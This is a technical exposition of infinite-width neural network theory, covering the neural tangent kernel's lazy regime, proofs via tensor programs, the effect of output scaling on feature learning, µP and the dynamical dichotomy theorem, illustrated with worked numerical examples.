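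The theorem assumes the NTK parametrization, in which each hidden matrix is $W=w/\sqrt n$ and gradient descent updates $w$, whose entries start as standard Gaussians. During training, the factor $1/\sqrt n$ shrinks both the gradient with respect to $w$ and the effect of each change in $w$ on $W$, so $W$ moves $n$ times less than it would if gradient descent updated $W$ directly with the same learning rate.

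### One hidden layer, step by step

Yang and Littwin start with one hidden layer and a readout that does not train. Let $g=Wx$, $z=\phi(g)$ and $f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v\cdot z$, where the entries of $W$ and $v$ start as standard Gaussians. (This $W$ is the input matrix, which needs no factor of $1/\sqrt n$ because the input dimension does not grow.)

Suppose the network sees $x_t$ and its error there is $e$. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights of unit $i$ is $v_i\,\phi'(g_i(x_t))\,x_t/\sqrt n$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes that unit's value at any other input $x$ by

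$$\Delta g_i(x)=\frac{\eta e}{\sqrt n}\,(x_t\cdot x)\;v_i\,\phi'\bigl(g_i(x_t)\bigr).$$

Every factor except $1/\sqrt n$ has an ordinary size, so each hidden coordinate moves by order $1/\sqrt n$. The activation changes by about $\Delta z_i(x)=\phi'(g_i(x))\,\Delta g_i(x)$. The output adds up $n$ such changes, each with weight $v_i/\sqrt n$:

$$\Delta f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\Delta z_i(x)=\eta e\,(x_t\cdot x)\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^2\,\phi'\bigl(g_i(x)\bigr)\phi'\bigl(g_i(x_t)\bigr).$$

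Backpropagation multiplies by the readout weight $v_i$ when it computes the update to a unit's hidden weights, and the output layer multiplies the unit's activation by $v_i$ again. The unit's contribution to the change in the output therefore contains $v_i^2$, which is never negative, so with an increasing activation function such as the ReLU, no two units' contributions have opposite signs. By the law of large numbers, the average over units converges to $\mathbb E[\phi'\phi']$, and $(x_t\cdot x)\,\mathbb E[\phi'\phi']$ is the part of the NTK that comes from the hidden weights.

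For two inputs of length 1 with inner product 0.5, a third of the ReLU units are active on both. If $\eta e=1$, the output at $x$ rises by $0.5\times\tfrac13$, or about 0.167. At width 10,000, a unit that is active on both inputs and has $v_i=1$ contributes to this by moving 0.005. With all constants set to 1, the orders of magnitude are:

| Width $n$ | Move of one hidden coordinate | Its effect on the output | All $n$ effects, aligned | All $n$ effects, random signs |
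|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last column shows that a very wide network would not learn at all at this learning rate if the moves had random signs instead of being aligned.

The calculation so far covers one step. After $t$ steps a coordinate has moved by at most order $t/\sqrt n$, which still vanishes for any fixed $t$. In the limit, the slopes $\phi'(g_i)$ are therefore the same as at initialisation, so their average is too, and the next step uses the same kernel. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the same estimate for continuous training, where the kernel is of order 1 and its rate of change goes to 0. The output can still change because it is a sum of $n$ terms scaled by only $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the kernel is an ordinary average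 and can't move further than its typical term does.

The error in the Taylor expansion is negligible at large width. The next term is of order $1/n$ per coordinate, and summing $n$ of them with weights of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives at most order $1/\sqrt n$. The ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so a unit that switches on or off can have a larger error. But only units within about $1/\sqrt n$ of zero can switch, and they make up a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the layer.

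### What a second hidden layer adds

With two hidden layers there is a matrix $W^2$ whose rows and columns both grow with $n$, and training uses it in both directions. The backward pass sends the signal $d$ from the second layer to the first through the transpose of $W^2$. The first-layer weights change accordingly, the first layer's activations shift, and the next forward pass sends that shift back up through $W^2$. If one ignores the nonlinearity of the first layer, the second layer therefore moves along $W^2(W^2)^\top d$. Writing $W$ for $W^2$, coordinate $\alpha$ of this vector is

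$$\Bigl(\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}^2\Bigr)d_\alpha\;+\;\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}d_\gamma\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}W_{\gamma\beta}.$$

The first sum contains squares and converges to the weight variance $\sigma_W^2$, so the first term is a multiple of $d_\alpha$. The second term converges to Gaussian noise that is independent of the readout weights. When the output layer multiplies by $v_\alpha$ and averages over the coordinates, the noise averages to zero. The first term remains because $d_\alpha$ contains $v_\alpha$, so the product contains $v_\alpha^2$.

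So the alignment that was automatic with one hidden layer now depends on the backward pass using the same matrix as the forward pass. Treating the transpose as an independent matrix gives the right kernel at initialisation but fails after a single training step, because it turns all of $W^2(W^2)^\top d$ into noise. Training the first layer then has no effect on the output.

In the two-layer ReLU example, someone who used the shortcut to follow training would lose the first layer's contribution of 0.236 and predict a response of 1.115 instead of 1.351. (Yang and Littwin write that the output would not move at all, but by their own formula the contribution of the second layer's weights remains.)

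Adding more layers raises no new conceptual difficulty. Yang and Littwin say that these two small networks cover essentially all the core ideas, and the rest is bookkeeping.

### Why earlier proofs went one architecture at a time

Jacot and colleagues used induction on depth to prove that the kernel stays constant for fully connected networks. They treat everything below the last hidden layer as a smaller network, which by assumption already follows a constant kernel, and then bound how far the weights and activations of the next layer can move. The induction requires the layer widths to go to infinity one after another, starting at the bottom. A recurrent network has no bottom layer in this sense, because it applies the same matrix at every time step.

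Later proofs for fully connected networks directly bounded the kernel's drift, with high probability. Proving such a bound requires tracking how a disturbance passes through the network's particular layers, so convolution and normalisation layers need their own estimates. By 2021 several papers had worked out what the infinite-width kernel should be for convolutional, recurrent, attention-based and graph networks. According to Yang and Littwin, none had formally proved either that the kernel converges at initialisation or that it stays constant during training.

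They instead write the whole training run as one program, which computes the first forward pass, the derivative of the loss, the backward pass, the update, the second forward pass, and so on up to step $t$. The program's length doesn't depend on $n$, so the Master Theorem applies.

It may seem that a trained matrix is no longer a random matrix and so has no place in such a program. But a gradient update to a matrix is an outer product of two vectors that the program has already computed. Applied to a new vector $h$, the hidden matrix after one step gives

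$$W_1h=W_0h+\frac{\eta e}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(\frac{z\cdot h}{n}\Bigr)d,$$

where $z$ is the activation that entered the matrix during the step and $d$ is the backward signal at its output. The original random matrix still does the multiplying, and the correction is an existing vector times an average over coordinates. Since the corrections vanish as $n$ grows, the program keeps track of $\sqrt n$ times each change, which has coordinates of ordinary size.

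Writing out the training run in this way raises two complications. First, the output and the derivative of the loss are single numbers rather than vectors with $n$ coordinates, so the program needs an instruction for averages to compute them. The version of the Master Theorem in *Tensor Programs II* covers only programs that look like the first backward pass, so Yang and Littwin use a more general version from *Tensor Programs III*. Second, every number in a program has to converge to a constant, but the initial outputs converge to Gaussian random variables. Yang and Littwin therefore fix the initial outputs and use the distribution of the readout weights given those values, which differs from the original distribution by an amount that vanishes with width.

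The remaining step is to show that the resulting update is the NTK. Yang and Littwin split the change in the output into contributions from paths, where a path is a route through the network from a trained matrix to the output. Each contribution pairs a path for the training input with a path for the input $x$. In the limit, a pair contributes only if both paths go through the same matrices in the same order. In a fully connected network, each path pairs only with itself. In a convolutional network with average pooling, a path through one pixel can pair with a path through another, because both use the same filters. The architecture determines which pairs contribute, but their contributions always sum to the NTK.

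### The solution for squared loss

A constant kernel makes the training equation solvable at every moment, and not just at the end. With all the training inputs $X$, targets $y$, squared loss and continuous steps, the errors on the training set obey

$$f_t(X)-y=e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\bigl(f_0(X)-y\bigr),$$

and at any other input the output is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\bigr)\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

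If the kernel matrix is invertible, the matrix exponential goes to zero and the network fits every training target exactly. This holds even if the labels are random.

In the three-point example, the targets are 1, 2 and 2 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If the initial function is zero and $\eta=1$, the outputs at the three training points at time 1 are 0.89, 1.67 and 1.52. The prediction at 0.5 is 1.28 at that time and converges to 1.5 with further training, while the prediction at 3 is 0.53 and converges to 0.75. By time 5 all three training errors are below 0.02. Stopping early gives a different function from training to the end, but both are weighted sums of the same three kernel functions.

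### Conditions

Depth, data and the number of training steps stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. The number of steps matters because the proof adds up one small move per step. At width 10,000, with moves of 0.01, a hundred moves in the same direction would shift a coordinate by 1, so it would no longer be near its initial value. With squared loss and an invertible kernel matrix, the moves shrink as the error does, so their total stays bounded. The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot be used to calculate how wide a network must be for a given length of training.

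St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi distinguish two effects of depth in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. If depth is large relative to width, the kernel is highly random at initialisation, as Hanin and Nica found. If width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards, the kernel is deterministic but stops distinguishing between inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, the kernel between any two different inputs that are not exactly opposite tends to a quarter of its value for an input with itself. The ratio is 0.45 in the example with two hidden layers, and it falls towards 0.25 as depth grows. They also show that the predictor can stay informative if one limits the depth according to how close together the data points are and stops training early.

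The theorem extends easily to other batch sizes, learning-rate schedules, several outputs and layers whose widths grow in a fixed ratio. Momentum and weight decay also fit into a program, but Yang and Littwin note that the kernel will then generally change from step to step. For example, weight decay that shrinks every weight by 1% per step also shrinks the initial random weights, at any width, and this changes the kernel. Whether the kernel stays fixed therefore depends on the training procedure but not on the architecture.

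For attention, the theorem again covers only scores of the form $q\cdot k/n$, not the usual $q\cdot k/\sqrt n$.

The ReLU is a less obvious borderline case. The theorem requires activation functions whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial, and the ReLU satisfies that. But the proof also applies the Master Theorem to the derivative itself, in a version that does not allow jumps, and the ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Yang and Littwin mention another version that replaces the smoothness requirement with a condition called rank stability, which they expect to hold generically but call subtle to check. I would be surprised if the conclusion failed for the ReLU, but the proof as written does not quite cover it.

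### Change in the hidden layer as a whole

St-Arnaud and colleagues also object to calling this regime lazy. They accept that each hidden unit ends up close to where it began, but argue that the hidden layer as a whole does not, because the norm of its change, $\|z_t-z_0\|$, does not vanish as the width grows. They conclude that infinite width does not imply static features.

The premise is correct and follows from the derivation above. A vector of $n$ changes, each of order $1/\sqrt n$, has a norm of order $\sqrt{n\cdot 1/n}=1$. If the norm vanished, the output could not change, because the readout weights have a norm of only about $\sqrt n$ and are multiplied by a further $1/\sqrt n$. This is consistent with Yang and Littwin, who use "order $1/\sqrt n$" to describe a vector's typical coordinate and note in a footnote that the common convention refers to the norm instead.

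The effect on features depends on the size of this change relative to the representation. The representation has $n$ coordinates of order 1, so its norm is of order $\sqrt n$. At width 100, a change of norm 1 can rotate a representation of norm 10 by at most about 6 degrees. At width 1,000,000, the same change can rotate a representation of norm 1,000 by at most about 0.06 degrees.

The same comparison applies to their theoretical result that the inner product $z_t(x)\cdot z_t(x')$ changes during training even in the limit. This inner product is a sum over units, not divided by the width $n$, and it starts at order $n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of norm 1 in vectors of norm $\sqrt n$ can alter it by at most order $\sqrt n$. At width 1,000,000, that is a change of at most about 1,000 in a quantity of about 1,000,000. The feature kernel is this inner product divided by the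 width, so it changes by at most about 0.001. This difference in scale is hard to see in the proof, which sets the initial inner product equal to an average per unit but leaves the other terms as sums. The unnormalised inner product can therefore vary during training while the feature kernel still converges to its initial value.

St-Arnaud and colleagues keep the last hidden layer finite while the others become infinitely wide. The units in that last layer move by a nonvanishing amount, as they do in any finite network. This doesn't conflict with a theorem in which every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

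Their experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers, at two widths, on part of text8, a standard collection of English text. At each width, they measured how far the last hidden layer moved, averaged over inputs. The last two columns below give the growth expected if the network were lazy and the growth expected if each unit moved by an amount that does not depend on width.

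| Quantity | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 | Measured growth | Expected if lazy | Expected if moves per unit are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the change | 4.90 | 10.56 | ×2.16 | ×1 | ×1.73 |
| Largest change in one unit | 0.096 | 0.138 | ×1.44 | about ×0.6 | about ×1 |

Both quantities grow faster than either column predicts. The largest change in a single unit increases with width, although St-Arnaud and colleagues cite these numbers as a case in which the changes in individual units vanish. If the networks met the theorem's conditions and were wide enough for the limit to be a good guide, the norm should have stayed roughly level. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not report the learning rate or the number of training steps, so it is unclear whether the two networks trained in comparable ways. They also do not report the norm of the representation itself, which is needed to judge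 whether a change of 10.56 is large or small. Even with this information, two widths with a spread of about 20% across inputs would be weak evidence for a trend.

Yang and Hu showed that the word representations of an infinitely wide lazy network are useless for judging which words are related. St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that this depends on using a single hidden layer with no nonlinearity, because two ReLU layers already produce correlated representations at initialisation. The representations are correlated, but the correlations don't distinguish related words from unrelated ones. Each word in this experiment is a vector with a single 1, so all pairs of different words have inner product 0. The network therefore gives every pair, whether "cat" and "dog" or "cat" and "parliament", the same cosine similarity, about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two.

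### Features as directions

A better objection is that a feature need not be a single unit. Interpretability researchers often look for features in linear combinations of units, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in such a combination, as they can in the network's output.

For a unit vector $u$, the projection $u\cdot z$ is typically of order 1 before training. If $u$ points in a random direction, training changes the projection by order $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. If $u$ points along the readout weights $v$, the projection is essentially the network's output, and training changes it by order 1. So the hidden layer of a lazy network does change, and along some directions it changes as much as in any other network.

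These directions are few, however. For any fixed list of inputs, the changes span at most as many directions as there are inputs, while the number of dimensions grows with $n$. The changes also add little information that is not already in the output. In the network with one hidden layer, each $\Delta z_i(x)$ is a sum over training steps of an error times $(x_t\cdot x)\,v_i\,\phi'(g_i(x))\,\phi'(g_i(x_t))$. The change along any of these directions is therefore a weighted sum of functions of $x$ that were fixed at initialisation, with weights that depend on the training errors. A network trained to recognise cats does acquire a direction that tracks its answer to whether the picture shows a cat, but in the limit it does not acquire a separate detector for ears unless a fixed-kernel fit to the cat labels happens to produce one.

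Standard tools would also fail to detect the change. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, depends only on the inner products between representations. Divided by the width, these inner products are the feature kernel, which does not change. Researchers also use linear probes, which are readouts fitted to the hidden layer to test what information it contains. Reading the trained output from the normalised representation $z/\sqrt n$ takes weights with a norm of order $\sqrt n$, which a fixed penalty on large weights rules out. In the limit, a probe fitted with such a penalty therefore makes the same predictions on the trained network as on the untrained one. To find what training changed, a researcher would have to subtract the initial activations or already know the readout weights.

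The aggregate change lets the network's output learn but leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged, so a second task starts with the same kernel as the first. Changing the kernel requires scaling the weights and learning rates differently, so that each coordinate can move by order 1.

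## How the scaling of weights decides between fixed and learned features

Multiplying a network's output by a large constant $\alpha$ can make its training lazy at any width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) proved in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that training becomes lazy as $\alpha$ grows. The result doesn't depend on layers or infinite width, and it holds for almost any differentiable model whose output starts near zero.

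### The output multiplier

If $\alpha$ is 1,000, the parameters have to move only about a thousandth as far to change the output by a given amount. Over such a short distance, the model stays close to its first-order expansion, so it trains like a linear model.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues quantify this with

$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2},$$

where $h(w_0)$ is the model's initial output, $y$ is the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. If $\kappa$ is far below 1, the model can remove its error before its first derivative changes noticeably. Replacing $h$ by $\alpha h$ multiplies the second derivative by $\alpha$ and the squared first derivative by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial output stays bounded. One way to guarantee that is to subtract the untrained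 network's output, so that training starts from exactly zero.

They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$ so that training runs at a similar speed for every $\alpha$. They then prove that, over a fixed training time, the parameters stay within order $1/\alpha$ of their initial values and the output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of the linearised model's output. The constants can grow exponentially with training time, though for squared error the bound grows only with the square of the number of steps.

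Large initial weights have the same effect. In a ReLU network with $q$ weight matrices and no biases, multiplying all the initial weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. Doubling the initial weights of a network with four matrices is therefore like setting $\alpha=16$, again provided the initial output stays bounded.

Chizat and colleagues tested this on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They kept the width fixed and raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped substantially and then levelled off. In a second experiment they widened the network and trained it with $\alpha$ at 10 million, and on average 100% of the ReLU units were active on the same inputs before and after training. This lazy version reached 61.7% on test images, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training. However, it also reached only 61.0% on its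 training images, which they attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. Some of the 28-point gap therefore reflects slow optimisation. They also cite a linearised network, designed for the purpose, that reached 77.4%.

### Why wide networks are usually lazy

With one hidden layer of $n$ units, the output multiplier is easy to compare with the width. Write the network as

$$f(x)=\frac cn\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x).$$

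Chizat and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such a network becomes lazy in the limit whenever $c$ grows without bound along with $n$. The NTK parametrization divides by $\sqrt n$, which amounts to $c=\sqrt n$, so the output multiplier grows with the network's width. If $c$ stays fixed, the network instead approaches the mean-field limit, in which the units keep moving and a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of their weights changes. Simon and colleagues trace this way of scaling down the output to the shallow networks of Mei and colleagues.

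Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on inputs with 100 dimensions, using a teacher network with three hidden units. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gave high test error as the width grew. Dividing by $n$ kept the test error close to zero even for wide networks.

### A linear example

A network without a nonlinearity is simple enough to solve exactly, and it already shows the effect. Let

$$f(x)=\frac cn\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,(u_i\cdot x),$$

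and train both layers on two perpendicular inputs of length 1, $x_1$ with target 1 and $x_2$ with target 0. Let $a_i=u_i\cdot x_1$ and $b_i=u_i\cdot x_2$ be the hidden values. Suppose that at the start the averages over units of $a_i^2$, $b_i^2$ and $v_i^2$ are all 1, and those of $a_iv_i$, $b_iv_i$ and $a_ib_i$ are all 0. Standard Gaussian weights satisfy these conditions up to errors of order $1/\sqrt n$. Both outputs are then 0 at the start, so only the first one is wrong.

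A learning rate of $n/c^2$ makes the output start moving at the same speed whatever $n$ and $c$ are. With continuous steps on the squared error, and with $e=1-f(x_1)$ for the remaining error, the weights obey

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=\frac ec\,v_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac ec\,a_i,\qquad \frac{db_i}{dt}=0.$$

The $b_i$ stay put because a correction at $x_1$ moves $u_i$ only in the direction of $x_1$, and the output at $x_2$ never becomes wrong. (It would need the average of $b_iv_i$ to leave 0, and that average changes only if the average of $a_ib_i$ is nonzero, which in turn requires the average of $b_iv_i$ to be nonzero.)

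Now let $A=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2$, which is the feature kernel of $x_1$ with itself, and let $p=\frac1n\sum_i a_iv_i$, which equals $f(x_1)/c$. The average of $v_i^2$ starts at the same value as $A$ and follows the same equation, so it always equals $A$. This leaves

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{2e}{c}\,p,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{2e}{c}\,A.$$

The quantity $A^2-p^2$ therefore never changes. It starts at 1, so

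$$A=\sqrt{1+\bigl(f(x_1)/c\bigr)^2}.$$

The width does not appear in this formula. At the end of training $f(x_1)=1$, and the feature kernel depends only on the multiplier:

| Multiplier $c$ | Kernel of $x_1$ after training | Kernel of $x_2$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10, which is $\sqrt n$ at width 100 | 1.005 | 1 |
| 100, which is $\sqrt n$ at width 10,000 | 1.00005 | 1 |

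A network with 10,000 units can thus match any row of the table. With $c=1$, a unit that starts with $a_i=1$ and $v_i=1$ ends with $a_i=1.55$, and one that starts with $a_i=1$ and $v_i=-1$ ends with $a_i=0.64$. With $c=100$, both units keep $a_i$ within about half a percent of 1.

These changes affect which inputs the network represents as similar. Before training, the representation of the mixture $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ has cosine similarity 0.71 with those of both $x_1$ and $x_2$. After training with $c=1$, the similarity is 0.77 with $x_1$ and 0.64 with $x_2$. If the targets were swapped, the mixture's representation would become more similar to that of $x_2$ instead. In the lazy limit, the targets don't affect these similarities.

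As in the NTK calculation, the terms of the initial output have random signs and mostly cancel, while the changes from training are aligned and add up. If the network divides by $\sqrt n$, moving each unit by order 1 would therefore change the output by order $\sqrt n$, so the units can move only by order $1/\sqrt n$ for the output change to stay bounded. If it divides by $n$, the units must move by order 1 to change the output by order 1. The drawback of dividing by $n$ is that the initial output shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so in the limit the untrained network outputs 0 everywhere.

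### Parametrizations of deep networks

It was not obvious how to do this with several hidden layers. Chizat and colleagues called the usual initialisation, with variance of order $1/n$ in the hidden matrices, essentially mandatory for wide deep networks, because others make the initial gradients explode or vanish. They also noted that networks initialised this way are bound to become lazy as they widen. Yang and Hu (2020) point out in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that some deep versions of the mean-field limit shrink the hidden weights further, to variance $1/n^2$, and that the network's function then does not change during training.

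Yang and Hu kept the usual hidden initialisation and asked what else one can scale. They consider every parametrization of the following form for a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers and weight matrices $W^1,\dots,W^{L+1}$. Each matrix is $W^\ell=n^{-a_\ell}w^\ell$, and gradient descent trains $w^\ell$. The entries of $w^\ell$ start as Gaussians with standard deviation $n^{-b_\ell}$. The learning rate is $\eta n^{-k}$, where $\eta$ does not depend on the width. (Yang and Hu write $c$ for $k$, hence their name for the family, abc-parametrizations.) Four choices of these exponents matter most:

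| Parametrization | $a$: input, hidden, output | $b$: input, hidden, output | $k$ | Moves of last hidden layer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learning rate of order $1/n$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | fixed kernel |
| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0, none, 1 | 0, none, 0 | −1 | $n^0$ | learned features |
| Maximal update (µP) | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | $n^0$ | learned features |

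Different rows can describe the same training run, because raising every $a_\ell$ by some amount, lowering every $b_\ell$ by the same amount and lowering $k$ by twice as much leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It is easier to compare each matrix $W^\ell$ by its initial size $n^{-(a_\ell+b_\ell)}$ and its effective learning rate $n^{-k-2a_\ell}$. In these terms, µP differs from the NTK parametrization only in that its output weights start $\sqrt n$ times smaller and every matrix below the output layer has a learning rate $n$ times larger. Dividing the NTK network's output by another $\sqrt n$ and multiplying the overall learning rate by $n$ produces exactly these differences. So µP extends the $c=1$ setting of the linear example to deep networks.

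Raising the learning rate does not make the standard parametrization, the default in PyTorch, learn features in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu show why with a linear network that has two hidden layers of width $n$ and trains only the matrix between them. With learning rate $n^{-k}$, the first step changes the output by the error times $n^{-k}\,\|V\|^2\,\|h\|^2$, where $V$ contains the output weights and $h$ is the first hidden layer. Since $\|V\|^2$ is about 1 and $\|h\|^2$ is of order $n$, this change is of order $n^{1-k}$ and blows up with width unless $k\ge1$. With $k=1$, the second hidden layer moves along $V$, so each of its coordinates changes by only about $1/\sqrt n$. This vanishes as $n$ grows, and the network is still lazy. They checked the prediction by training ReLU networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The largest learning rate that worked fell like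 $1/n$ in the standard parametrization and stayed constant in µP.

Dividing the output of a standard network by $\sqrt n$ fixes this, because a constant learning rate then moves both the output and the last hidden layer by order 1. The first hidden layer would still stand still, with moves of only $1/n$, so µP also makes the input weights learn $n$ times faster. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable parametrization in this family in which training changes every layer as much as possible and the initial output weights also contribute fully. (Practitioners mostly use it to carry learning rates tuned on a narrow model over to a wide one.)

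Even in µP, individual hidden weights hardly change. At width 10,000, an entry of a hidden matrix starts at around 0.01, and a training step changes it by around 0.0001, or 1% of its size. In the NTK parametrization, the change is around 0.000001. The small changes in µP still matter because the 10,000 changes feeding into one unit line up with the activations they multiply, so together they shift the unit's input by about 1. A researcher who looked only at how much typical weights changed could therefore mistake a feature-learning network for a lazy one.

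### The dichotomy theorem

Yang and Hu call a parametrization stable if the hidden values start at an ordinary size and both they and the output stay bounded during training as the width grows. They call it nontrivial if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit. Their Dynamical Dichotomy theorem states that every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization either learns features or trains by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. The definitions alone don't imply this, because feature learning concerns the hidden layers and kernel training concerns how the output changes over training.

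The proof rests on how far a hidden coordinate moves. A gradient step changes $W^\ell$ by the effective learning rate times the backward signal times the activations that entered the matrix. When the new matrix multiplies the next activations, the result includes the inner product of two activation vectors, which is of order $n$. The backward signal is about as large as the output weights. For a hidden matrix, each coordinate above it therefore moves by about

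$$n^{-k-2a_\ell}\;\times\;n\;\times\;(\text{size of an output weight}).$$

In the NTK parametrization this is $n^{-1}\cdot n\cdot n^{-1/2}=n^{-1/2}$. In µP it is $1\cdot n\cdot n^{-1}=1$. The input matrix has no factor of $n$ because the input dimension stays fixed, and its higher learning rate in µP compensates for this. Yang and Hu define $r$ so that the largest of these moves is of order $n^{-r}$.

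Stability rules out a negative $r$, since the hidden values would then blow up. If $r$ is positive, every move vanishes, the activation function acts only through its slope at the starting point, and the output responds linearly to each error. The kernel then stays fixed for the same reason as in the NTK limit. If $r=0$, the moves are large enough for the curvature of the activation function to matter. With a fixed kernel, doubling the learning rate would exactly double the change in the output. This is impossible with tanh, because doubling the learning rate doubles the move that enters the tanh, but the result can never exceed 1. Yang and Hu also prove that the feature kernel must change for some data when $r=0$, so the representations cannot always just rotate.

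The theorem covers fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The activation function must be tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU, although Yang and Hu believe that generic nonlinearities behave the same way. Some restriction on the activation is necessary, because a linear network can learn features and follow a fixed kernel at the same time. This happens in the linear example if the output weights $v_i$ are frozen. With $c=1$, the feature kernel of $x_1$ then rises from 1 to 2, but the tangent kernel stays constant because it depends only on the frozen weights and the inputs.

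In a feature-learning limit, the network's output must start at exactly 0, as in the linear example, and it stays non-random during training, so different random initialisations lead to the same function. The network therefore no longer corresponds to an NNGP, and the NNGP cannot serve as its Bayesian prior.

In the theorem, "learns features" requires only that the hidden layers move by an amount that does not vanish, for some dataset at some step. In the linear example, nothing would move if all the targets were 0. With $c=30$ at every width, the example counts as feature learning even though its feature kernel rises by only 0.06%.

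The exponents also describe how a family of networks changes with width, rather than a property of one trained network. A network with 10,000 hidden units that divides its output by 10,000 belongs to the mean-field family with $c=1$, but also to an NTK family whose output carries an extra constant factor of 0.01. The two families have different limits even though both contain this network. At a given width, it is more useful to ask how large the effective multiplier is. In the linear example, the amount of feature learning varies smoothly with that multiplier. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the passage from lazy to rich training as a crossover and notes that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model.

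### Adaptive optimisers and other architectures

Most large models are trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. On the first step, it essentially replaces each entry with its sign. The tensor programs used for gradient descent could not express these entrywise operations for a hidden matrix, where both dimensions grow with the width. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) therefore added an instruction that builds a matrix from two vectors $x$ and $y$ by setting its entries to $\phi(x_\alpha,y_\beta)$, and proved a Master Theorem for the extended language.

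Yang and Littwin found the same split between feature learning and kernel behaviour for every optimiser that processes gradients entry by entry, including Adam, even though Adam can turn small gradients into large updates. In the kernel case, however, the change in the output is no longer proportional to the error. For instance, Adam's first update depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, so with a single example, doubling the error doesn't change the update.

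The same work by Yang and Littwin extends the feature-learning limit, µP, which Yang and Hu had derived only for fully connected networks. It gives both the µP limit and the tangent-kernel limit for any architecture that a tensor program can express, trained with plain gradient descent or Adam. Feature learning in the infinite-width limit is therefore architecturally universal too, in the sense that convolutional networks and transformers both have such a limit, which can be derived by the same mechanical rules. Since both limits are universal, the representations frozen in the tangent-kernel limit are a result of how it scales the weights.

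### What the feature-learning limit gives up

In the lazy limit, one computes a kernel once for each architecture and can then apply it to any dataset. The µP limit has no such formula. For one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input $\xi$, squared error and a learning rate of 1, Yang and Hu's limit is

$$f_t(\xi)=\mathbb E\bigl[V_t\,\phi(U_t\,\xi)\bigr],$$

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+e_t\,\phi(U_t\xi_t),\qquad U_{t+1}=U_t+e_t\,\xi_t\,V_t\,\phi'(U_t\xi_t),$$

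where $\xi_t$ is the training input at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the error on it. The pair $(U_t,V_t)$ describes one typical hidden unit. Both values start as independent standard Gaussians, and the other units influence this one only through the error $e_t$, which is the same for all of them. The errors and the inputs enter the update of $U_t$, so the distribution of the hidden units after 100 steps depends on all 100 examples. A new dataset requires a new calculation from the start.

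In general even the current function is not enough to predict the next step. Yang and Hu give an example with ReLU units. An untrained network in the µP limit outputs 0 everywhere, and a training step changes that. A network that very large learning rates have pushed into a state where no unit is ever active also outputs 0 everywhere, but its gradients are 0 and it never changes again. Both networks have the same outputs and the same errors, and yet they respond differently to the same next example. (In the linear example the output does determine the feature kernel, but that is a peculiarity of the linear case.)

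The amount of computation also grows quickly. After a single step, the expectation generally has no closed form because $\phi'$ appears inside $\phi$. A polynomial activation function gives exact answers, but the degree of the polynomial to be averaged grows like $2^t$. In deeper networks, every step adds a Gaussian variable, its covariances with all the earlier ones, and the correction for using the same matrix in the forward and backward passes. Yang and Hu could therefore check the nonlinear limits for only a few steps. They compared the limits with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, using 100 random initialisations each, and found good agreement.

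A linear network with one hidden layer is the exception, because in the µP limit it behaves exactly like a small network with one hidden unit per input and output and specific nonrandom initial weights. For the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, three hidden units are enough. This made it practical for Yang and Hu to compute the limit for Word2Vec word representations and few-shot recognition of Omniglot characters, where it outperformed the fixed kernels.

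### Dynamical mean-field theory

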